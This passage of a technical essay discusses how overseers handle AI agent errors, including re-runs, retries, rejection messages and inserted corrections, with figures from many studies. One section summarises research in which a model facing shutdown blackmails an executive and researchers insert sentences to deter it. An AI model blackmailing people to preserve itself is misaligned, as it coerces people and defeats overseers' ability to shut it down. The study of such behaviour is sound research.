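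Programmers usually prevent duplicates with an *idempotency key*, a label on a request that lets the receiving service ignore a second request with the same label. This is less reliable with agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the model writes the request again each time, so a key computed from the first version may not match the second. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a tool call times out and the agent can't tell whether it took effect. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions called another, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the right key every time. A harness that attaches the key itself would avoid this problem, but a key only prevents duplicate payments and can't recall one sent to the wrong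 supplier.

The overseer therefore has to judge an irreversible action before the harness executes it, when rejecting it still only means deleting a proposal. The drawbacks are that the agent has to wait and the overseer has to decide without seeing the result.

Checking actions in advance can also help with ordinary mistakes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained a neural network on past runs to recognise faulty actions before the agent took them. When it flagged one, the agent saw the warning and chose again, which makes this a retry. The pass rate rose by 14.69% on average across four benchmarks and three agents. Zhuang and colleagues tested an AI safety monitor that reviewed every proposed action, with less encouraging results. GPT-5.4 completed far fewer tasks with the monitor than without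 it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed about as many. The monitor looked for unsafe actions rather than mistakes in the task, which may explain why it helped less. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to check emails and payments in advance and ledger entries afterwards, since the harness can reverse ledger entries.

### The arithmetic of re-running until approval

Suppose the accountant judges every step as soon as the agent finishes it, catches 90% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. The agent still gets 5% of its steps wrong. Each output then has one of three fates:

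- It is right and the accountant accepts it: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.
- It is wrong and the accountant accepts it: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.
- The accountant rejects it: the remaining 9.25%.

The harness re-runs each rejected step until the accountant approves. If every re-run is independent and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is 0.5/90.75, or 0.55%. The chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.9945²⁰, or about 90%, compared with 36% without an overseer. The accountant has to give 20/0.9075, or about 22, verdicts per batch. About half of the two rejected steps per batch were right, but rejecting a right step adds little more than an extra verdict, because the re-run will probably be right too.

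The gain depends on accurate verdicts. When Vasudev and colleagues tested re-runs on HotPotQA, an AI critic that predicted failed runs played the accountant's role, and both agents scored two or three points lower than they did unassisted. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the re-runs produced no gain like the one in this example.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula. Let a be the chance that an output is right and accepted, s the chance that the checker accepts it at all, and N the largest number of outputs the checker will look at. The chance of ending with a right output is

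(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one output. Extra re-runs increase only the second factor, so the chance of success cannot exceed a/s.

Suppose the agent gets a hard step wrong 80% of the time. The chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, a, is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the total chance of acceptance, s, is 0.27. The accountant accepts an output after 3.7 attempts on average. Although they are as careful as before, about 30% of what they accept is wrong because they have many more errors to catch.

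| Most outputs the accountant will judge | Hard step: right output accepted | Hard step: wrong output accepted | Hard step: nothing accepted | Step the agent always gets wrong: wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% | 53% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 4% | 65% |

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error does. An attempt at the hard step is about 2.4 times (0.19/0.08) as likely to add a right output as a wrong one. If a wrong entry in the ledger does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, the accountant should not re-run the step. For an ordinary step, the ratio is about 180.

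If the agent always gets the step wrong, re-running it can only do harm. Suppose the accountant has an independent 10% chance of missing each wrong output. After they reject the first one, three re-runs give a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance that an error slips through. If the agent makes the same wrong match each time, an accountant who caught it once will probably catch it again, so the risk is lower. The risk is highest when each re-run is wrong in a new way, because the re-runs continue until a wrong output looks right.

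The accountant's own mistakes can cause the same problem. If they wrongly believe that a payment belongs to the April order, they will reject the correct match to the March order every time and keep re-running the step until the agent matches the payment to the April order.

### How often a model repeats its mistakes

The 90% success rate assumes that every step has the same 5% chance of error. Suppose instead that 5% of steps are of a kind the agent always gets wrong, and that it always gets the rest right. Its average error rate is the same, but re-running until approval leaves the success rate at 36%, because the agent keeps producing wrong outputs for those steps until the accountant misses one. The number of verdicts rises from 22 to 30.

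Real agents fall between these extremes. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved school competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. In practice they did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the same effect for numerical estimates. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected hundreds of answers per model to each question. For a given question, the answers were independent in that one answer's deviation from the model's typical answer did not predict another's. But the typical answer was often far off, and this accounted for about 91% of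 the variation in error. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7%, and making the sampling more random changed the averaged error by at most about 1%. The figures don't carry over directly to agents, because these models had no tools and averaging answers is different from having an overseer pick out a good one. But they show how re-runs can be independent, as the formula requires, and still keep failing on the same step.

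Evidence from a setting closer to an agent's steps is more encouraging. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models handle 73 simulated aircraft emergencies three times each. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it performed that step in at least one of its other two runs between 44% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these errors were therefore lapses that another attempt might fix. However, these were complete new runs, and a re-run from the same context may repeat more of the earlier behaviour.

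Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs by four of the models. In 54%, a model left out or reversed a correct action without giving a reason, although it had handled that step properly in another run of the same scenario. In 39%, it gave a reason that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. For example, one model left the standby battery off while restoring power because it thought the electrical-fire procedure required this. Some of these mistaken reasons appeared in several models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 12 models, succeeded on 40% of the tasks in scenarios where shared misconceptions were common, and on 80% of a comparison set. An overseer who can read the agent's reasoning may be able to use this to decide whether to re-run the step. A re-run is a reasonable bet if the agent forgot something, but an agent that gave a mistaken reason is likely to reason the same way again.

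Re-running the step with a different model helps less than it would if the models made independent errors. In Iyengar's mathematics data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had trouble with largely the same problems, even though they come from different developers. Splitting the attempts between them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

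AI judges share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Asking for nine judgements instead of one hardly changed the results on those problems, but it raised success by up to 4.8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

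### Why re-runs need a limit

Software researchers studied the same problem before agents were common, using automated tests instead of an overseer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted program was to be wrong. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that needed many were mostly hard ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even if computing power was free. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

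A stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs than Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. If the company upgrades the invoice agent, it should check whether the accountant's catch rate is still 90%.

Repeated rejections are evidence that a step is hard. In the extreme case where the agent always fails on 5% of steps and always succeeds on the rest, a first rejection means a 49% chance that the step is one it can't do, and a second raises that to 94%. With a less extreme mix of steps, the chances would be lower but would rise in the same way.

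A retry limit also needs a next step for when it is reached. In Iyengar's test of coding agents with an AI checker and a single attempt per problem, discarding the attempts that the checker rejected lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker threw out correct work and nothing replaced it. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, gives each kind of failure a sequence of responses and a budget. When the budget runs out, the system has to escalate or stop. It can also block a repeat of the same failed action when there is no new evidence. Blocking repeats is especially useful when the cause is outside the model. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying helps with temporary faults but wastes time and money when a file is missing or a service is unavailable.

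Suppose that once the invoice agent's re-runs are used up, the accountant writes the output themselves and never makes a mistake. The table gives the share of batches that are fully right and the number of steps per batch that the accountant has to write.

| Re-runs allowed per step | Every step has a 5% chance of error | The agent always gets 5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%; 1.9 steps | 90%; 1.9 steps |
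| One | 90%; 0.2 steps | 83%; 0.9 steps |
| Three | 90%; almost none | 71%; 0.7 steps |
| No limit | 90%; none | 36%; none |

Re-running a rejected step once saves the accountant between half and nine-tenths of the writing, but lowers reliability by up to 7 or 8 points. Two more re-runs save at most another 0.2 steps per batch and can lower reliability by a further 12 points. One re-run is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows which kind of error the agent makes. If the second output is also wrong, the overseer should explain the mistake, write the step themselves or stop the task.

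## Telling the model the step was wrong and letting it retry

Unlike a re-run, a retry gives the model a rejection to read, perhaps with an explanation, and in most harnesses the failed attempt too. Explanations usually help, but the failed attempt can do harm. The rejections in the experiments below came from programs, answer keys or AI models, except in a set of cases from real users' sessions.

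### What a rejection can contain

Suppose a customer has 12 open invoices and the invoice agent has matched a payment to the wrong one. The accountant can choose how much to tell the agent about the mistake.

| Information | Example | Invoices still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "That step was wrong." | 12, since the fault may lie elsewhere in the step |
| Location | "The match was wrong." | 11 |
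| Reason | "That invoice was issued after the payment arrived." | 5, if seven are too recent |
| Permitted alternatives | "It can only be 1017 or 1029." | 2 |

A shortlist narrows the choice most, but it helps only with this payment. The reason stays in the context for the rest of the batch, so the agent can apply it to later payments.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared four kinds of message on 50 small text adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, the game engine ran it, and the harness returned a message if a command was impossible. The model had four attempts in total. In one game it planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. Every retry included the rejected plan, along with one of these messages:

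| Message | Games solved, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error, giving the number of the impossible command | 28% | 16% |
| Location and the rejected command, in labelled fields | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and up to 12 possible commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The list of possible commands accounted for most of the gain, and the layout made almost no difference to the number of games solved. On 15 of the games, the model given the raw error solved no more with eight attempts than with four.

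These results barely test whether the location helps, because the raw error already gave the number of the failed command and the command itself was in the rejected plan, so the second message added almost nothing. The list nearly gave the answer away, and in the spork game it included the winning command. A game engine can produce such a list automatically, but an accountant who has narrowed 12 invoices to two has already done most of the work of finding the right one.

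In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used larger models to measure how much more an explanation helps than a bare rejection. A model attempted each problem up to ten times. After a wrong answer, it received either "The answer is wrong!" or an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes the full solution. With explanations, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. That was 26.7 percentage points, or eight problems, more than with bare rejections. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 10.6 points. The researchers masked only the final answer, so an explanation could still lead the model through much of the solution.

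Even with this help, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. An AI annotator classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds. On each of four tests, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the model failing to act on clear feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option that the harness had already rejected. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, which suggests setting a low limit on retries.

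An explanation of why a step was wrong can be as short as the name of an error type. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents warnings that named a type of error, such as a repeated action or an unmet precondition, but did not suggest a replacement. The detector labeled 62% to 93% of actions correctly, depending on the benchmark and the agent. The agents improved on average even though many labels were wrong.

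### Pointing out an error without solving it

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested messages that show where an error is and the evidence for it, but not the solution. As a model works through a maths problem, a program picks out its equations and checks numerically whether the two sides of each agree. If they don't, the program deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a message that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct". The message gives the two values that disagree and ends by introducing another attempt at the step. It is worded as if the model had written it, and the faulty line stays in the context so that the message can refer to it. The program intervenes at most three times per problem.

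They ran three open-weight models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each with the checker and five times without.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Share of answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

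Accuracy on unflagged answers hardly changed, and the answers became only 6% to 7% longer. Of the answers that were wrong without the checker and contained an error it could detect, 21% to 51% were right with it, depending on the model, so pointing out the error often wasn't enough. None of the models had been trained to respond to such messages.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the message. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems that the model solved on some runs but not others, where a re-run would often succeed too. Elimelech and colleagues did not test deleting the faulty line and generating it again without telling the model it was wrong.

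Many of the flagged answers also needed no help. Without the checker, 37.6% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, and the checker found an error in at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. Since it flagged over half of all answers, about half of the flagged ones must have ended up right. Either the model recovered from the error or the checker was mistaken, which can happen because it checks each equation without knowing the problem's assumptions.

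### How a failed attempt can cause its own repetition

Keeping the wrong output in the context has a cost, at least for small models. Gumaan measured it by comparing the probability that a model writes a particular action before and after the harness records that the action failed. The *corrective gain* of the record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes action a after context C, and o is the error message. Harnesses keep the record to make a repeat less likely. G is positive if the record has that effect and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

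The record contains both the text of the failed action and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, n, that the system had received the call. The change in the log-probability of a repeat, −G, is then the sum of two parts:

- **Copying:** log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C), the effect of having the action's text in the context.
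- **Meaning:** log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)), the further effect of learning that it failed.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools. The failed calls were correct calls with one small fault, such as a missing argument, and the faults were the same for all six models. The gain was negative for every model and averaged −17.4. Copying accounted for 14.5 of that drop, or 83%. The error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because the tool and the argument appeared in it again. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, error messages made repeats slightly less likely, but this effect was much smaller than that of copying.

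Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose on average from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was much smaller.

The models differed widely. The failed call's share reached 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B. When the models always chose the most probable continuation, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, but almost all of those cases came from the three SmolLM2 models. Two of the other three models never repeated the call exactly.

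The models were about as likely to repeat the failed call after a bare error category as after a long message that named the correct argument, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help either. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat more likely, as did a second failure. Taking the call's text out of the context did reduce repeats. Replacing it with a short description of the fault removed 76% of the effect, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well.

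Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks. The model again always chose the most probable continuation. One remedy blocked the model from generating the exact text of a call that had already failed.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
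| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and blocks the call's exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaces the call and blocks its text | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Removing or blocking the text reduced repetition without solving more tasks. In one run, the agent got around the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same bad call. A model that stops repeating its mistake still has to find a correct step, and reasons and alternatives can help with that. The success rate was highest with the instruction not to repeat, but the difference is only four tasks, and Gumaan has no explanation for it.

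### Whether to clear the context before a retry

The worst harness in that table deletes every trace of the failure, yet Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before each new attempt. The argument rests on a mathematical model of an agent that attempts a task of T steps up to K times. Each step goes wrong with probability ε₀ in a clean context, and with a higher probability ε₁ once the context contains a failed attempt. A whole attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in the first case and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ in the second. The chance of at least one success is

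- 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ if failed attempts stay in the context
- 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ if the harness clears the context each time.

With p₀ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.3 and three attempts, the agent succeeds about 76% of the time if failed attempts stay in its context and 88% if they are cleared. Clearing always does better in this model because p₁ is assumed to be lower than p₀, and each clean attempt succeeds independently with probability p₀.

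Gumaan's and Yang's findings are compatible. Deleting a failed call removes a bad example from the context, but it also restores the situation that led to the mistake, so the next attempt is a re-run. Gumaan's agent ran with randomness switched off, so re-running the step did not give it a new random sample. Yang's advice suits the same cases as a re-run, where a model that samples at random has made a chance error.

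Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action. Rolling back and then adding a message that describes the mistake meets both conditions. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues described earlier, a GPT-5.4 agent that went back to a checkpoint also did much better with a summary of the failed attempt than without one.

Yang's evidence that failed attempts harm later ones is weak. It comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in a software benchmark on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 98.6%. Yang attributes the whole gap to failed attempts contaminating the context, and infers that later attempts succeed 11% of the time. But the gap likely has another cause, which is that the problems left after the first attempt are the hard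 ones. Yang's formula fits the result, but it has one adjustable number and would match a single data point whatever the cause.

Two other coding agents in the same paper restarted from a clean context and also solved far fewer problems than predicted for independent attempts. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of problems at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, against a predicted 86.7%. Fitting the contamination formula to those figures gives a success rate of about 7% for later attempts, even though the context contained no failed attempts. Yang recognises that problem difficulty explains these two gaps but does not allow for it when analysing Verdent's gap.

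### Whether larger models have the same problem

Gumaan tested six models, all much smaller than those behind commercial agents. Within each family, the larger model copied less. A trend line through all six reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which is omitted, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem, since errors in the history also lowered the accuracy of large models, except when they reasoned before answering. But the wrong answers in those histories hadn't been rejected, so the experiments don't test retries.

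*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tests this more directly. A coding agent made 449 first attempts at 75 tasks based on real Python bugs, and 181 failed. New attempts with no memory of the failure succeeded in 29.8% of those cases. The agent did somewhat better when given the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson that a model had written from it, or both, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an early look at part of the data, the transcript had appeared to add 18.6 points, which shows how misleading a small pilot can be. There was no sign that remembering the failure hurt this agent's performance.

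Larger models do sometimes repeat themselves. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), agents working in a computer terminal faced changes that broke their usual approach. GPT-5.5 repeated a failed strategy, or a superficial variant of it, in 9.8% of runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 27.8% and Grok-4.20 in 40.7%. After one repeat, GPT-5.5 repeated again on the next step 9% of the time and Grok-4.20 did so 45% of the time. Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem before changing its strategy, though this is only a correlation. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that works like the block. Two Llama 4 models generated 25 answers per round, and the harness dropped any it had already rejected. Both models improved but still fell short of their target scores.

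Repeating a failed call can also be right. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made tool calls fail at random 15% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually repeated the same call in just under 60% of cases, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B never did so immediately and tended to abandon correct ideas. When the tools' behavior also changed, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 44%. If an error message reports only that a call failed, the model can't tell whether the call was wrong or the service was down.

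Some evidence involves rejections by real people. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected moments from real sessions when an agent had behaved badly, then had nine leading models write the next turn from the same point. AI judges scored the responses.

| What the situation called for | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting a user's rejection instead of repeating an equivalent action | 36.5% |
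| Changing approach after repeated failures | 25.0% |
| Applying a fix that the error message had named | 40.9% |

These rates are lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the cases come from moments when another model had already gone wrong. A response could also fail for reasons other than the behaviour being tested, and across the whole benchmark only 38% of failed responses clearly showed that behaviour. The ranking of the models is more informative than the rates, and it shows that the best model overall isn't necessarily the best at taking correction. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score but applied the named fix in only 27.8% of cases, compared with 57.8% for Kimi-K3.

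### When the rejection is mistaken

Early research on self-correction found that models asked to review their own work abandoned correct answers because they could not reliably judge their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the harness used the answer key to send back only the wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review without feedback.

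Models have improved since then. Many now reason at length and check their work before answering, and the agents Duan and colleagues studied repaired about half of their errors unaided. Agents also constantly get outside feedback from tests, error messages and search results. But mistaken rejections are still a problem, and they do more damage in a retry than in a re-run, because the model is told that its correct output was wrong, and a model that follows the message will replace it.

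The accountant in the earlier example wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, so about half of their rejections are mistaken. Suppose the agent abandons its correct output after 20% of these mistaken rejections, an explanation fixes 70% of the mistakes the agent would otherwise always make, and a retry, like a re-run, fixes 95% of chance errors. If the accountant rejects a step a second time, they write it themselves. The table gives the share of fully correct batches and the number of steps per batch the accountant has to write.

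| | One re-run | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 5% chance of error | 90%; 0.2 steps | 88%; 0.3 steps |
| The agent always gets 5% of steps wrong | 83%; 0.9 steps | 86%; 0.5 steps |

Telling the model the step was wrong works better than simply re-running the step when the agent would repeat its mistake, and slightly worse when the mistake was random. The advantage depends on the explanation. Vasudev and colleagues found little difference between silent and explained rollbacks, but their explanation was a generic warning, which gives the model little information for correcting the mistake.

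### Writing a useful rejection

In the invoice example, the harness should first undo the ledger entry and remove the failed call from the context. The accountant could then write:

> I have undone the match for payment 3318. It went to an invoice issued after the payment arrived, and this customer doesn't normally pay in advance. Invoices 1017 and 1029 were open when the payment arrived. Check the payment reference against both. If neither fits, or you find evidence of an advance payment, leave it unmatched and tell me.

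The message gives the location and the state of the ledger, so the agent doesn't try to reverse the entry again. It describes the mistake without quoting the failed call. The reason it gives is a fact the agent can check and apply to the customer's other payments, and the last sentence gives the agent a way to respond if the accountant is wrong.

The accountant only has to write the reason. The harness can add the first sentence automatically and find the open invoices with a database query, much as the game engine listed the possible commands. If the accountant already knows which of the two invoices is right, and the reason won't matter for later payments, entering the match themselves is quicker than explaining it.

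## Supplying the correct output

An overseer who knows the right output can supply it instead of having the model retry. This works even on a step the model would get wrong every time, but the overseer has to be able to do the step. Often nobody checks what they supply. People made the corrections in the web studies below. In the other experiments, researchers, programs or AI models wrote the inserted text, and AI judges scored most of the results.

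### Three ways to supply an answer

In the earlier example, the invoice agent matched payment 3318 to an invoice issued after the payment arrived. This time, the accountant knows the payment belongs to invoice 1029 because the customer said so on the phone. After the harness undoes the wrong entry, the accountant can supply the right one in three ways.

The harness can replace the step. It deletes the faulty tool request, writes one in the same format to match 3318 to 1029, runs it and adds the result. The model then reads a correct match that looks like its own work.

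The accountant can instead send the match as an instruction: "Match payment 3318 to invoice 1029. The customer confirmed this by phone." The model then writes the request itself, with its own reasoning, and can object if the ledger conflicts with the instruction. It can also misapply the instruction, so the accountant has to check the result.

The accountant can also take over. They pause the agent, make the match by hand, split the next payment between two invoices while still in the ledger, and hand control back. If the harness doesn't include these actions in what the model reads next, the agent may try to match payments that are no longer open.

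| Way of supplying the answer | What the context contains afterwards | Who carries out the step |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The correct request and its result, in the model's own format | The harness |
| Instruction | A message from the accountant, then the model's own reasoning and request | The agent |
| Takeover | A log of the accountant's actions, or nothing | The accountant, often for several steps |

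In the earlier tests, Li and colleagues either sent the agent an AI-written action as a message or had the agent carry it out as given. Neither method worked consistently better, but a different model wrote the actions for each method.

In all three cases the ledger ends up right, but the context may contain nothing that supports the entry. After a replacement, the phone call appears nowhere in the context. If the agent later reviews this customer's account, it may find no reason for the match and undo it. It also can't apply the reason to the customer's next payment. If the accountant changes the request but leaves the model's reasoning in place, the context contains an argument for one invoice followed by a match to another. The accountant can't always write new reasoning to go with the request, because the interfaces of leading proprietary models don't accept inserted reasoning (Napa,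 Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*).

### Hand-written text and text the model generates itself

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measured how much an inserted sentence changes what a reasoning model does. In one scenario, the model works for a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The researchers took runs that ended in blackmail and, at influential points in the reasoning, inserted a sentence that might deter it, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. They did the same for whistleblowing in a second scenario.

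The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. These sentences are all off-policy. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue many times from the exact point of insertion and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences changed it much more and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table also shows how insertions affected the 128 characters that followed them. The first figure is the share of insertions that had no effect on this text, and the second is the share that changed the model's plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but carried on as before.

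| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5%; 64.7% | 14.0%; 78.5% | 9.2%; 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1%; 64.2% | 25.7%; 70.5% | 24.2%; 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6%; 62.0% | 17.8%; 77.8% | 22.5%; 48.6% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4%; 67.4% | 7.1%; 87.4% | 32.3%; 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences changed the plan almost as often as the model's own sentences did, but they had far less effect on the final decision, probably because the change didn't last. An overseer who checks only the next step may therefore conclude too early that a correction has worked.

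In mathematics, however, the model ignored hand-written sentences less often than its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Matching an invoice is probably closer to mathematics than to a decision about blackmail, since the accountant supplies a fact that the agent can use directly.

The hand-written sentences were also stock phrases, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while the model's own sentences fitted the passage, which may explain some of the difference in effect. But when an AI agent chose sentences with access to the probabilities the model assigned to them, those sentences still had less effect than the model's own. None of the inserted sentences was the correct output for a step, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about supplying corrections.

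In a related test from the same paper, the researchers removed a sentence, let the model continue, and counted how many times they had to repeat this before the idea stayed out of the text. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, but plans were harder to remove. Replacing one bad match may therefore do little to prevent bad matches on later payments if the invoice agent's plan to match them by amount alone is still in the context.

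### Whether models notice that their text has changed

A model will take a replaced step for its own work only if it can't detect the edit. Napa and colleagues edited the reasoning of four open-weight models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They deleted, inserted or paraphrased steps, or replaced all of the reasoning with another model's. The models detected edits only slightly more often than chance when warned that edits were possible, and no more often than chance without the warning. They detected edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own.

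When the models were told that one step had changed and asked to find it, they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the general knowledge questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent. They seem to detect text that is out of place, regardless of who wrote it, so they should usually not detect a supplied invoice match that is correct and relevant.

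Inserting text that is badly out of place can ruin the rest of a model's output. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used a program to replace the word "the" with a random word, such as "scarf", while 19 open-weight models were answering simple questions. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of the answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Models reported the substitution in fewer than one in a thousand answers. When they commented on the odd word, they typically attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. Unlike a sensible correction, a half-finished edit might be as out of place as these substitutions.

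Commercial models are better at recognising inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model consistently preferred one option. They then inserted AI-written text that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never denied writing text that was its own. With more elaborate prompting, it recognised up to 95% of insertions presented as its own reasoning.

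Whether a model recognised inserted text as foreign was largely separate from whether it abandoned that text. The insertion most like a replaced step was a complete earlier answer that the researchers had made up. In 28% of those cases, Claude returned to its own preference without identifying the answer as foreign, and in 4% it identified the answer as foreign but kept it. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised the text, while a conflict with their preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it. Imitating the model's style would therefore do little to make it keep a correction. Adding evidence for the correction might do more, but these questions were matters of taste, so there was no evidence to add.

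*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a mechanism that might let a model recognise a supplied answer. According to the paper, Llama-3.1-70B forms an internal representation of the intended topic while it reads the question, and can report when the start of its answer departs from that topic. When the researchers replaced this representation with one from a different question, the model wrongly reported that somebody else had inserted the answer it had written. A correction on an unexpected subject should therefore be easier to recognise than one that changes only an invoice number.

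In ordinary use, models rarely remark on text they didn't write. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations with a replaced turn, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on it. A general warning that text might be inserted made models more likely to recognise and abandon insertions, but also more likely to deny writing text that was their own. It's probably better to label the corrected step itself, as LangChain's software can do, than to tell the agent at the start that some of its history may be edited.

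### People who take over from web agents

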